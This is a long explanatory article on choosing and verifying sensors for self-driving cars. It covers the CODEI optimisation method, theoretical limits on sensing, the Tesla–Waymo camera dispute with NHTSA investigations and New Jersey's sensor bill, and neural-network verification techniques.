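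Cost limits how much redundancy a private car can have. In an undated fact sheet, Mobileye says that radars cost a tenth as much as lidars and proposes cameras and radars all around the car but only one lidar, facing forward. This gives three levels of redundancy ahead and two elsewhere. Beside and behind the car, the second model would have to rely on radar alone, despite radar's coarser resolution.

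### Turning a driving task into places to watch

Engineers can't compare every possible combination of sensors and mounting positions by hand. *CODEI*, the design method from Milojevic and colleagues, automates the search and starts from the driving task.

The perception requirements come from the obstacle checks the planner makes in simulation. Each check is an occupancy query, which tests whether the car would collide if it occupied a certain position at a certain time. Different planners produce different sets of queries. A lattice planner builds its path from a fixed list of short manoeuvres, so it checks fewer places than RRT*, a planner that keeps sampling random positions to improve its path.

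The next step works backwards from each query. Suppose the query is whether the middle of a junction will be free in 2 seconds. Another vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could reach it in that time from 28 metres away. Planning only 1 second ahead would halve that distance to 14 metres. The software samples the paths by which other vehicles could reach that spot and discards those that break the designer's assumptions, for example by going the wrong way along a lane. The starting points of the remaining paths are the places where perception must be able to detect a vehicle now.

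To find out what each sensor can detect, the researchers then treat the sensor and its detection software as one unit and estimate its miss rate and false-alarm rate from recorded drives in nuScenes. The rates depend on factors such as the object's distance, size and orientation, and whether it is day or night. A simulation traces rays from each mounting position to find how many pixels or lidar points land on an object and how much of the view the car's own body blocks. The researchers count a place as covered by a sensor only if the upper confidence limits of both error rates are below a chosen threshold.

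Choosing sensors is then a covering problem. The software divides the surroundings into cells, smaller near the car, and solves

minimise Σ cᵢ·xᵢ, subject to Σ aₙᵢ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every required cell n

where xᵢ is 1 if the design includes sensor option i and 0 if it doesn't, cᵢ is the option's cost, and aₙᵢ is 1 if the option covers cell n. A further constraint allows at most one sensor in each mounting position. In a tiny illustrative case, there are four requirements and four options:

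| Option | Price | Far ahead by day | Far ahead at night | Left side by day | Left side at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow camera | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wide camera | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forward lidar | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Roof lidar | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a car that drives only by day, the cheapest set is the two cameras, at a price of 3. If the car also drives at night, the cheapest set is the forward lidar with the wide camera, at a price of 7.

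The constraint requires only one sensor per cell, so the solution may have no redundancy. An engineer who wants two sensors on every cell can replace the 1 on the right-hand side with a 2. In the example, the cheapest set is then both lidars and the wide camera, and the price rises from 7 to 15. Two identical cameras still count as two sensors, so a developer worried about common causes of failure should require one sensor of each kind instead.

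In the study, this problem had 667 yes-or-no variables and about 250,000 constraints, and took 75 seconds to solve on a laptop-class processor. Milojevic and colleagues solved it about 3,000 times for each combination of vehicle, planner and task, with different weights on price, mass, power use and computation.

### Designing the rest of the car at the same time

The choice of sensor affects the rest of the system. A camera may be cheap and light but need a powerful computer, which uses more electricity and adds weight. To account for these effects, Milojevic and colleagues use the theory in Censi's *A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design* (2015). Andrea Censi also co-wrote the papers on rulebooks and *CODEI*.

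The theory describes each component by the functions it provides, the resources it needs and the possible ways to build it. A resource that one component needs can be a function that another provides. For example, the computer provides the computing capacity that the planner needs, and itself requires money, mass and power. The central assumption, called monotonicity, is that a component never needs fewer resources to provide more function.

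Monotonicity lets a solver handle circular dependencies. Suppose a delivery robot needs 100 watts plus 20 watts for every kilogram of battery, and must run for 2 hours on batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The solver starts with no battery and finds that 100 watts for 2 hours requires 1 kilogram. Carrying that kilogram raises the power to 120 watts, which requires 1.2 kilograms, and the calculation settles at 1.25 kilograms and 125 watts. If each kilogram of battery needed 100 watts to carry instead of 20, carrying it would use all the energy it stored. The required mass would then grow without limit, so no such robot is possible.

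The answer is usually a set of designs, called the Pareto front, rather than a single best one. A design belongs to this set if no other design uses less of one resource without using more of another. Engineers then choose from the set, for instance by deciding how much they will pay to save 50 watts.

The monotonicity assumption doesn't suit every problem. *codesign-mcdp* (2026), which describes a software library for the theory, cites separate research by Carlone and Pinciroli on designs that violate it. The paper also cites Censi's extension for uncertain components, which gives upper and lower bounds on the answer.

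### What the CODEI experiments found

Milojevic and colleagues designed a car for 205 simulated city scenarios, in dry and rainy weather, by day and at night. Their catalogue contained three vehicle bodies, five lidars, four cameras, seven computers and three planners, but no radar. For detection, they used one published network for cameras and one for lidars.

The design needed more resources when the researchers added scenarios, raised the speed from 30 to 50 km/h or planned 2 seconds ahead instead of 1. They could reduce these needs by assuming that no vehicle would approach from the left or from behind.

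The choice of sensor depended on which resource mattered most:

| Resource to minimise | Typical design |
|---|---|
| Computation | Lidar only, with a small computer |
| Power | One or two lidars |
| Mass | Mostly cameras, usually with the most powerful computer |
| Price | At least one lidar, usually with cameras |

Every lowest-price design that the researchers illustrate has at least one lidar, although the paper's abstract describes cameras as the preferred choice for cost-effective designs. For the hardest task, every design on the Pareto front includes a lidar, because the lidar systems had lower error rates over a wider range of positions.

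The choice of planner also mattered. The designs with the lowest resource use did not include RRT*, but when the researchers required a high average speed, such as 24 km/h in scenarios with a nominal speed of 30 km/h, all of them included it, together with the fastest-accelerating and most expensive vehicle.

These results shouldn't be used to decide what a car needs in 2026. The camera network dates from 2021 and estimates distance from a single camera, and Milojevic and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue may not include the latest technology. They also judge each detection separately, without tracking objects between images, which could make any sensor look worse than it would be in use. A developer could rerun the search with newer components. The best sensors would probably still depend on the task, the planner and which resource is scarce, but hard tasks might no longer need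 lidar.

### What no algorithm could recover

*CODEI* evaluates a sensor together with current detection software, so its results could change as the software improves. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate how well a robot could perform with a given sensor if it had the best possible software. They cite the dispute between Tesla and Waymo over camera-only driving as a motivating example.

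The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor. For a single decision, let q be the best success rate the robot could achieve with no sensor at all, and I the amount of information that a sensor reading carries about the true situation. The best success rate with the sensor, p, must satisfy

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose a robot would succeed half the time by guessing and its sensor provides 0.1 units of information (an illustrative value, in natural-logarithm units). No software could raise its success rate above about 72%. The limit is much less restrictive in an easier task. If guessing succeeds 90% of the time, the same amount of information limits the success rate to 99.9%.

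In one experiment, a robot had to choose among ten short paths through six randomly placed obstacles. Its depth sensor measured distance along a set of rays, with some random error and a 5% chance of missing an obstacle on each ray. With 5 rays, the calculated upper limit on the chance of avoiding a collision was 0.79. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieved about 0.86, so the denser sensor is better for this task whatever software the 5-ray robot runs. However, the limit was calculated from random samples and holds with 95% confidence.

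The calculation can rule a sensor out, but it can't show that a sensor is good enough. A limit of 0.79 disqualifies the 5-ray sensor if the task requires 0.85. If the task requires only 0.75, the sensor might still be inadequate, because real software may not come close to the limit.

For tasks with many steps, the limit can be too generous. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) explains that the earlier method measures a sensor's information as if nobody were steering the robot. A position reading seems to reveal a lot about an unsteered car, which could end up almost anywhere, but it reveals much less about a well-steered car, which stays near its path. Pacelli and Theodorou's method therefore assumes a level of performance, calculates how much information the sensor could provide at that level, and looks for the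 level at which the performance and the information are consistent.

The test used a simulated car that follows a figure of eight and measures its position but not its heading. With an accurate sensor, the new lower bound on the car's cost (a score for tracking errors and steering effort) was about 10% of the cost that a standard controller achieved. A bound based on the unsteered car was negative, and so useless. The new bound is a clear improvement, but it leaves a wide gap, which is widest for the accurate sensors that car companies argue about.

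Neither method can yet settle that argument. Majumdar and colleagues' method requires a formula for the probability of each sensor reading in each true situation, which is manageable for a few noisy rays but not for camera images of a street. It also becomes slow for long sequences of decisions. Two sensor sets for a car might differ only in whether they miss 1 conflict in 100,000 or 1 in a million, which is harder to detect than a difference between 0.79 and 0.86.

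### What the methods take for granted

All of these calculations require the task to be defined first. The resolution check needs the size of the smallest object that matters, *CODEI* needs a list of scenarios, and the performance limits need a score for success. The 205 scenarios in the *CODEI* study contain five kinds of vehicle and no pedestrians, so even a perfect solution would not show which sensors a car needs on a street where pedestrians may step out from behind parked vans.

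Omitting a scenario matters more when an optimiser chooses the sensors, because it removes any coverage that the listed scenarios don't require. An engineer choosing by hand often includes some spare coverage, partly by accident. When Milojevic and colleagues assumed that no vehicles would come from the left or from behind, the cheaper designs no longer had to cover vehicles approaching from those directions. If that assumption were wrong on a real street, a software update could not fix the problem if no sensor covered the area. Before ordering hardware, a developer can test for such omissions by adding a few dozen newly discovered scenarios and running the search again. If the best set of sensors changes, the original list was probably too short.

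## Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla builds cars that drive with cameras alone, while Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar. The companies disagree about sensors, but also about how well a car must drive. Cameras may be enough for a car that only has to drive about as well as a person, as even Waymo's co-chief executive accepts. The case for extra sensors is a good deal stronger if the car has to be much safer than a person, with nobody ready to take over.

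### Tesla's case for cameras

In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reasoned that since humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets, cameras and artificial neural nets are the way to a general solution.

This shows that light carries enough information for ordinary driving, but not that a car's cameras capture as much of it as eyes do, or that its software interprets it as well. Philip Koopman makes the second objection in an interview quoted in DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, where he says human brains are more powerful "because we understand". That objection will weaken if the software keeps improving. The limits of human sight are a more lasting problem for Musk's argument, because people also crash in fog and low sun.

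Musk's second argument is that conflicting sensors create ambiguity. Suppose a radar detects a stationary metal object ahead while the camera shows a clear road. Many car radars measure height poorly, so the echo may come from a bridge overhead. If it does, and the software acts on the radar, the car brakes unnecessarily. But if the software always follows the camera, the radar can't help when the camera misses a real obstacle.

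Tesla began removing the front radar from its cars in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Musk told the site's editor that radar had begun to lower the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best possible software worse, because that software could ignore any unhelpful reading. But Musk's claim may have been true of real software and the radar Tesla had at the time. He conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, so Musk's objection applies only to older radar.

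The third argument is about scale. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car Tesla sells, and those cars can supply recordings for training. In a post listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. At that rate the fleet covers about 330 million km a day, roughly the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a person at the wheel. So much driving must include many events that Waymo has never recorded. But when low sun washes out a camera's image, the recording contains little information about the car ahead, and more recordings of the same kind don't restore it.

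### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered these arguments in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he called cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly matching a human driver or for a driver-assistance product. For a driverless car, he said, weak sensing makes safety gains level off "way too early".

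Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla* describes the reasoning behind this. Getting from 90% to 99% reliability is the easy part, but each further nine takes roughly ten times as much effort as the one before. The risk is choosing the technology that improves fastest at first and discovering only later that it plateaus.

The table uses illustrative figures to show how such a plateau could arise. In it, the software's own mistakes fall tenfold at each stage of development, while situations that the sensors can't handle keep causing 50 misses per million pedestrian conflicts with cameras alone and 1 per million with all three kinds of sensor.

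| Stage | Misses from software mistakes | Total, cameras alone | Total, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 101 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 51 | 2 |

At the first stage the two cars are almost equally good, so a demonstration wouldn't show which is better. By the fourth, the camera car misses 25 times as many pedestrians as the other car. Cameras alone have a fixed 50 misses per million, so the camera car can never meet the illustrative budget of 10 used earlier, however good its software becomes. If the fixed rate were 5, it would meet the budget at stage 4. Dolgov's argument therefore depends on the height of the plateau, which his examples don't measure.

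The examples do show how a plateau could exist. In a dust storm in Phoenix, a Waymo car's camera showed almost nothing while its lidar clearly detected a pedestrian by the roadside. In another case, children ran after a dog on a completely dark street. The first example does not show that lidar works in every dust storm, because dust also weakens a lidar's light, and a thicker storm could make both sensors fail.

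Dolgov says the sensors aren't backups for one another, because Waymo fuses their readings into a single, fuller picture. But he also describes a car that used its remaining sensors to return to the depot after a branch got stuck on it where the wipers couldn't clear it. Fused sensors can also serve as backups, but a developer has to test that separately, by checking what the car can do without any camera data.

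Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the need for several kinds of sensor first. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote it, explained earlier that year that Waymo sets the level of safety first and then cuts sensors. Between its fifth- and sixth-generation cars, by its own published counts, Waymo went from 29 cameras to 13 and from 5 lidars to 4, and kept 6 radars. *CODEI* also chooses sensors by starting from the requirement. Tesla has done the reverse, choosing a cheap set of sensors first and relying on software to raise the level of safety.

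### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The best public record of how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility is a federal investigation. NHTSA opened a preliminary probe of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the probe to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

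NHTSA suspects a defect in the software meant to notice when the cameras have trouble seeing and warn the driver, not in the lack of radar. Tesla added this software when it moved to cameras alone in 2021. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

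Tesla started work on an update to the warning software the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that it couldn't search uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged because of limitations in its data and labelling, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. That weakens the argument from scale, because recordings from millions of cars are less useful if the company can't reliably find the relevant ones.

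In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In one, it asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer would need these figures to check a perception requirement. NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. In another request, it asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

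The request that attracted the most attention is for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek infers that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. That is a natural guess from the title, but the contents aren't public, and the document might equally describe a single incident or an engineer's proposal. Tesla had until 12 August to respond. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

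The nine crashes are good evidence that glare and dust can blind the cameras without the car detecting the problem. Radar would plausibly have helped detect a vehicle ahead, but it would have helped less with the pedestrian who died, because people reflect radar weakly. NHTSA's notice doesn't include how far FSD has driven in such conditions or how often people crash in them, so we can't use it to calculate a crash rate or compare FSD with human drivers.

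### Slowing down instead of adding a sensor

A careful driver slows down in fog, and a camera-only car could do the same. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which its cameras detect a stopped vehicle to 40 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² (illustrative figures again), the car can stop in time if it is travelling at 69 km/h or less. If it is travelling at 110 km/h when it detects the vehicle, it brakes but still hits it at about 91 km/h.

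So a camera-only car might satisfy a standard based on a careful human driver, like the one in the UN rules, by driving more slowly or by not driving at all in some weather. Extra sensors would then mainly let a car keep going when a camera-only car would have to slow down or stop. That matters a lot to a taxi company, but it's a weaker reason to require them by law. Slowing down is itself risky if faster traffic is coming up behind, and it works only if the car detects that it can see no farther than 40 metres. The defect alleged in EA26002 is a failure to detect this kind of limit.

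With FSD, the remedy for a blinded camera is to alert the driver. A passenger in the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, can't take over when the sun blinds it, because it has no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla uses cameras alone for both, but the Cybercab has to recognise the problem and stop safely by itself, which is a much stricter requirement than warning someone. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and the agency opened an inquiry the same day. The inquiry is about how Tesla certified a car without ordinary controls under the federal safety standards, so it may not produce any evidence about sensors.

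### What happened when Tesla removed radar

The clearest way to settle the dispute would be to remove one kind of sensor and change nothing else. Tesla came closest to doing this publicly when it dropped radar in 2021, and another NHTSA investigation covers the period that followed.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) is about "phantom braking", in which a car slows for no visible reason. Drivers typically reported losing 16 to 32 km/h at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Complaints to the agency grew from 99 by the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data correlated with the switch to cameras alone. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced complaints.

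Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA had identified no collisions when it closed the case in June 2026. The switch may have made false braking worse at first, which Musk's argument would not predict, but Tesla seems to have largely fixed the problem without bringing radar back.

It's still a poor experiment, because complaints rose and fell with recalls and media coverage, and Tesla was changing other parts of the software at the same time. Complaints about phantom braking also measure only false alarms, which a developer can reduce by accepting more missed obstacles.

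BEVFusion, a research detection system that a team at MIT published in 2022, allows a cleaner comparison because it comes in versions for different sensors. On the nuScenes recordings, the version with cameras and lidar scored 68.5 out of 100 for detecting objects, the lidar-only version 64.7 and the camera-only version 35.6. Camera networks have since closed much of that gap. The benchmark also favours lidar, because it excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar points, so a camera gets no credit for finding something the other sensors missed. As with most detection scores, nobody can convert a difference of 30 points into a number of crashes.

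A more useful test would record every conflict met by a car with all three kinds of sensor, including conflicts in glare, fog and darkness. Engineers would then retrain the software without one kind of sensor, replay the same conflicts and count how many pedestrians it failed to report in time for the car to stop. Waymo has the recordings for this. Tesla may already have done something similar, because NHTSA asked in its July letter for any validation of performance in poor visibility before and after the 2021 switch. If such tests exist, they could be more informative than anything either company has said publicly.

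### Comparing the two fleets

Many people skip such tests and compare crash records. The headline claims look decisive:

| Fleet | Claimed result | Person responsible for watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | 17 times safer than human drivers | None |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Three times the human crash rate | A monitor |
| Customers' Teslas using FSD | Seven or ten times safer than human driving | The owner |

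The first two come from TechRadar, which takes them from Electrek's reading of company data. The third is Tesla's own claim. American lawmakers asked NHTSA to check it, in questions published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

The last two rows both cover camera-only Teslas, yet their figures, taken at face value, differ by a factor of at least 21. Since the cars rely on the same kind of sensor, something else must cause the difference, such as the roads, the people supervising or the definition of a crash. The same factors could cause much of the gap between Waymo and Tesla.

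**Distance** is the simplest problem. TechRadar puts Waymo's driverless total at about 220 million miles (354 million km) and Tesla's at 380,000 miles (612,000 km). If human drivers had one injury crash every 400,000 km, an illustrative rate, they would have about 1.5 over Tesla's distance and nearly 900 over Waymo's. Over Tesla's distance, a fleet twice as safe as people would still have two or more injury crashes about 18% of the time, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have one or none about 19% of the time. Tesla's driverless record is therefore too short to show which of these fleets it resembles, while Waymo's is long enough that chance hardly matters.

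Supervision can distort a safety record in either direction. An attentive owner prevents crashes that the software would have caused, which makes FSD look safer than it is, but an owner who trusts the system too much may fail to prevent such crashes. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

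The fleets also drive in different places. Waymo chooses its cities and can suspend service in a storm, while owners use FSD on rural roads and highways all over the country. Each fleet should therefore be compared with people driving in similar places. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano tried to correct for this in a 2025 paper. They compared 56.7 million miles (91 million km) of driverless travel with human crash rates in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury. The company wrote the study, but its method is much better than a comparison with the national average.

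Tesla and NHTSA also use different rules for deciding whether FSD was involved in a crash. Tesla looks at the five seconds before the crash, a window the lawmakers questioned. In EA26002, NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was engaged during the last 15 seconds. If FSD steers badly and the owner takes over 8 seconds before the impact, the crash counts for NHTSA but not for Tesla. Senator Markey's office (2026) adds in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the reporting equipment, leaving Tesla's automatic system with no data. The crashes missing for this reason would tend to be the most severe.

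Many of the recorded failures have little to do with sensors. NHTSA has a separate investigation of FSD for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, which covered 58 incidents and 23 injuries when it opened. Radar can't tell red from green, so adding it wouldn't help a car that runs red lights. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it failed mostly because of its rules.

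Waymo's record is strong evidence that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can be safer than human drivers in the cities Waymo serves. It doesn't show that a car needs all three, because no camera-only fleet has driven comparable distances in those cities without supervision.

### New Jersey's sensor rule

New Jersey may settle the question by law before engineers settle it. The state's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would create a three-year pilot programme for driverless vehicles. Each vehicle would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the vehicle can avoid them while stopping safely. In practice, vehicles would need radar and lidar, which would exclude Tesla's current cars.

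The bill is not law. A Senate committee adopted this version on 11 May 2026 and sent it to the Budget and Appropriations Committee, where it remains, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*. LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) records that the matching Assembly bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 1 June. Popa's *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (2026) notes that New Jersey would be the first state to require particular kinds of sensor, and New York has a nearly identical bill pending.

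Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist and the bill's main sponsor, says there isn't enough evidence that a single type of sensor with software can handle what people can. His argument puts the burden of proof on the camera-only developer, which seems reasonable for a car without a driver, given what NHTSA has found about glare and dust.

A hardware rule is practical because an inspector can check it before the car carries any passengers. Legislators might want that because passing the bill's own performance test would be weak evidence of safety. Before removing the human driver, a company must complete 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) on the state's roads without a major incident in which the vehicle was at fault. Even a perfect result would show, with 95% confidence, only that such incidents happen less than once every 27,000 km, and a careful driver goes much farther than that between them.

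But counting modalities doesn't measure how well they work. The bill sets no detection range or miss rate, so a car with a mediocre radar and a mediocre lidar might qualify, while a camera-only car with an excellent record could not. It also doesn't define "distinct", so it's unclear whether a thermal camera would count as a second modality. Even a car with all three kinds of sensor might be unable to track anything after losing its camera images, if it fuses the sensors tightly. The rule is also less useful in bad weather than it looks, because the bill separately requires the state to draw up guidelines that prohibit driverless operation in extreme weather. The rule would help mainly in sudden glare or when something covers a lens.

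The bill could require a result instead of specific sensors. On a closed track, testers would blind every camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h and place a dummy pedestrian in its path, far enough away that the car could still stop. The car would pass if it stopped without hitting the dummy, whatever sensors it used. A camera-only car would almost certainly fail this test. A fairer test might blind only the forward cameras, or use a bright lamp instead of covering the cameras, and the state would have to decide which failures a driverless car must handle. Until there are agreed tests, a hardware rule may be defensible as a stopgap for a three-year pilot, but it would be a poor permanent standard.

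## Verifying the system before release

A track test with the cameras covered checks one requirement in one situation. Before release, a developer has to show that the car meets its whole specification wherever it will drive. Seshia and colleagues describe three inputs to formal verification: the system model S, the environment model E and the required property Φ. All three are uncertain for a learned driver, so developers combine several methods and then have to argue that the combined results are enough evidence that the car meets its specification.

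### What is uncertain in each input

S, the model of the system, is hard to get right even though the developer has every parameter of the network. A large network is too complicated for most verification tools to analyse exactly, so engineers often replace it with a simpler model, which may leave out important behaviour. S also goes out of date if the system keeps learning after release.

Verification also requires a model of the system's environment, which is harder to specify than the system itself. Seshia and colleagues note that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list everything the model should include. Verifiers traditionally handle the unknown by letting the environment do anything within set limits. Suppose the limits allow a pedestrian to run out from behind a van at any moment, even one metre ahead of the bumper. Every moving car then fails verification. If pedestrians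 may only walk, and only appear at least 10 metres ahead, a car at 30 km/h can pass, but the result doesn't cover a child on a scooter. A model learned from recordings of real pedestrians could fall between these extremes, but its parameters would also be uncertain, and the verifier would have to account for that uncertainty in its result.

The failures in Tempe and San Francisco illustrate why the specification Φ may be incomplete. Φ may also define the wrong behaviour precisely, and no verifier can detect that error.

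### Scenario tests and searches in simulation

A scenario test avoids most of the uncertainty in E by fixing the environment completely. Testers choose the road, the weather and how other road users move, then run the car and check the result against a pass mark.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tested four small networks that steer a simulated car at 32 km/h from a single front camera. Each test case was three laps by one network in clear weather, in fog, at night or in low sun. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, so a lap failed if the car drifted more than 0.67 metres from the centre.

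Passing a test on a foggy road is good evidence of how the system behaves on that road in that fog, but it doesn't show how the system behaves in fog half as thick. Testers can't try every scenario, because ten features with five settings each already make nearly 10 million.

A program can choose the scenarios more cleverly. In falsification, it scores each simulated run by how close the car came to breaking a rule, using a measure such as robustness, and picks the next scenario to push the score down. In this illustrative search, a car at 30 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian, and low sun slows detection:

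| Run | Pedestrian appears at | Sun | Delay before braking | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | High | 0.5 s | 5.0 m |
| 2 | 12 m | High | 0.5 s | 2.0 m |
| 3 | 12 m | Low | 0.8 s | −0.5 m |

The third run is a counterexample, which engineers can replay and study. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied this method to an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to follow the centreline of a runway. They described runway scenarios in a programming language that assigns probabilities to features of the scene, and ran them in a flight simulator. They sorted the failures by kind, confirmed the causes with specialised tests and retrained the network on what they had found. The retraining eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the system overall.

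A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because the program may have looked in the wrong places. Random sampling gives a weaker but measurable result. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a toolbox for this purpose, has TaxiNet's aircraft start 5 metres from the centreline and taxi for 100 metres while random noise corrupts the images. The requirement is to finish within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability. The number of runs comes from

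n = ln(2/β) / 2ε²

where ε is the allowed error in the estimated probability and β is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, n is 381. The aircraft did not meet the requirement.

The rarer a failure must be, the more test runs a developer needs to verify that it is. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than one pedestrian conflict in 100,000, for example, a developer needs about 300,000 simulated conflicts without a miss. A data centre can run that many, but the result applies to the street only if the simulated conflicts resemble real ones in their frequency, their variety and the images they produce.

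### Proofs about a neural network

A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. The usual method, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the network's output can't leave. If that output range lies within the safe limit, the output is safe for every input in the original range.

The calculated range can be much too wide. Suppose a brightness x lies between 0 and 1, and two units inside the network each pass x on unchanged. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A tool that records only ranges calculates 0 to 1 for each unit, and therefore −1 to 1 for the output. If it splits the input range into ten equal parts and handles each separately, the calculated output range narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1. The best tools also track how each unit depends on the input, and split the range only where necessary.

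These tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But these problems are far smaller than those a car would pose. For instance, the object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down network on images 52 pixels square, while the images from a car's camera may be 3,840 pixels wide.

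The proofs also cover much less than a network's ordinary accuracy suggests. One benchmark uses networks that researchers had trained specifically to be provable. "Certified" accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that no change of the stated size to any of the pixels would alter the answer:

| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
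|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 of full brightness | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Some of the gap in the first row is there because the tool ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

A more basic limit is that someone has to state the property as a condition on the network's inputs. That works for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, because "another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for those five numbers. But no one can write down the ranges of several million pixel values that mean "a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a van".

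Researchers have mostly settled for verifying systems against small changes to a given image. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Allowing larger changes doesn't solve the problem because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set of pixel changes wide enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also allows images that no camera could produce. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make a similar objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* and instead calculate how an image can change as the scene's geometry changes.

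Ghalan and colleagues blend two simulated images from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of separate pixels. To set the safe limit, they calculate how far a constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways in a time T:

y = v²T²·Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. With their values, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.67 metres in about 1.85 seconds. On one of the two roads, the calculation covered every strength of the disturbance at 133 camera positions within minutes. Checking only the end points would have cleared one network whose worst steering came at an intermediate strength.

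Blending a clear image with a foggy one comes closer to a real condition than adding pixel noise does. But the networks only steer, all the evidence comes from a simulator, and the researchers call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary. A half-and-half blend also doesn't quite look like thin fog, because real fog hides distant objects first.

### Following an error around the loop

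A wrong steering command moves the vehicle, which changes the next image and may make another error more or less likely. Closed-loop analysis includes this feedback, which proofs about single images omit.

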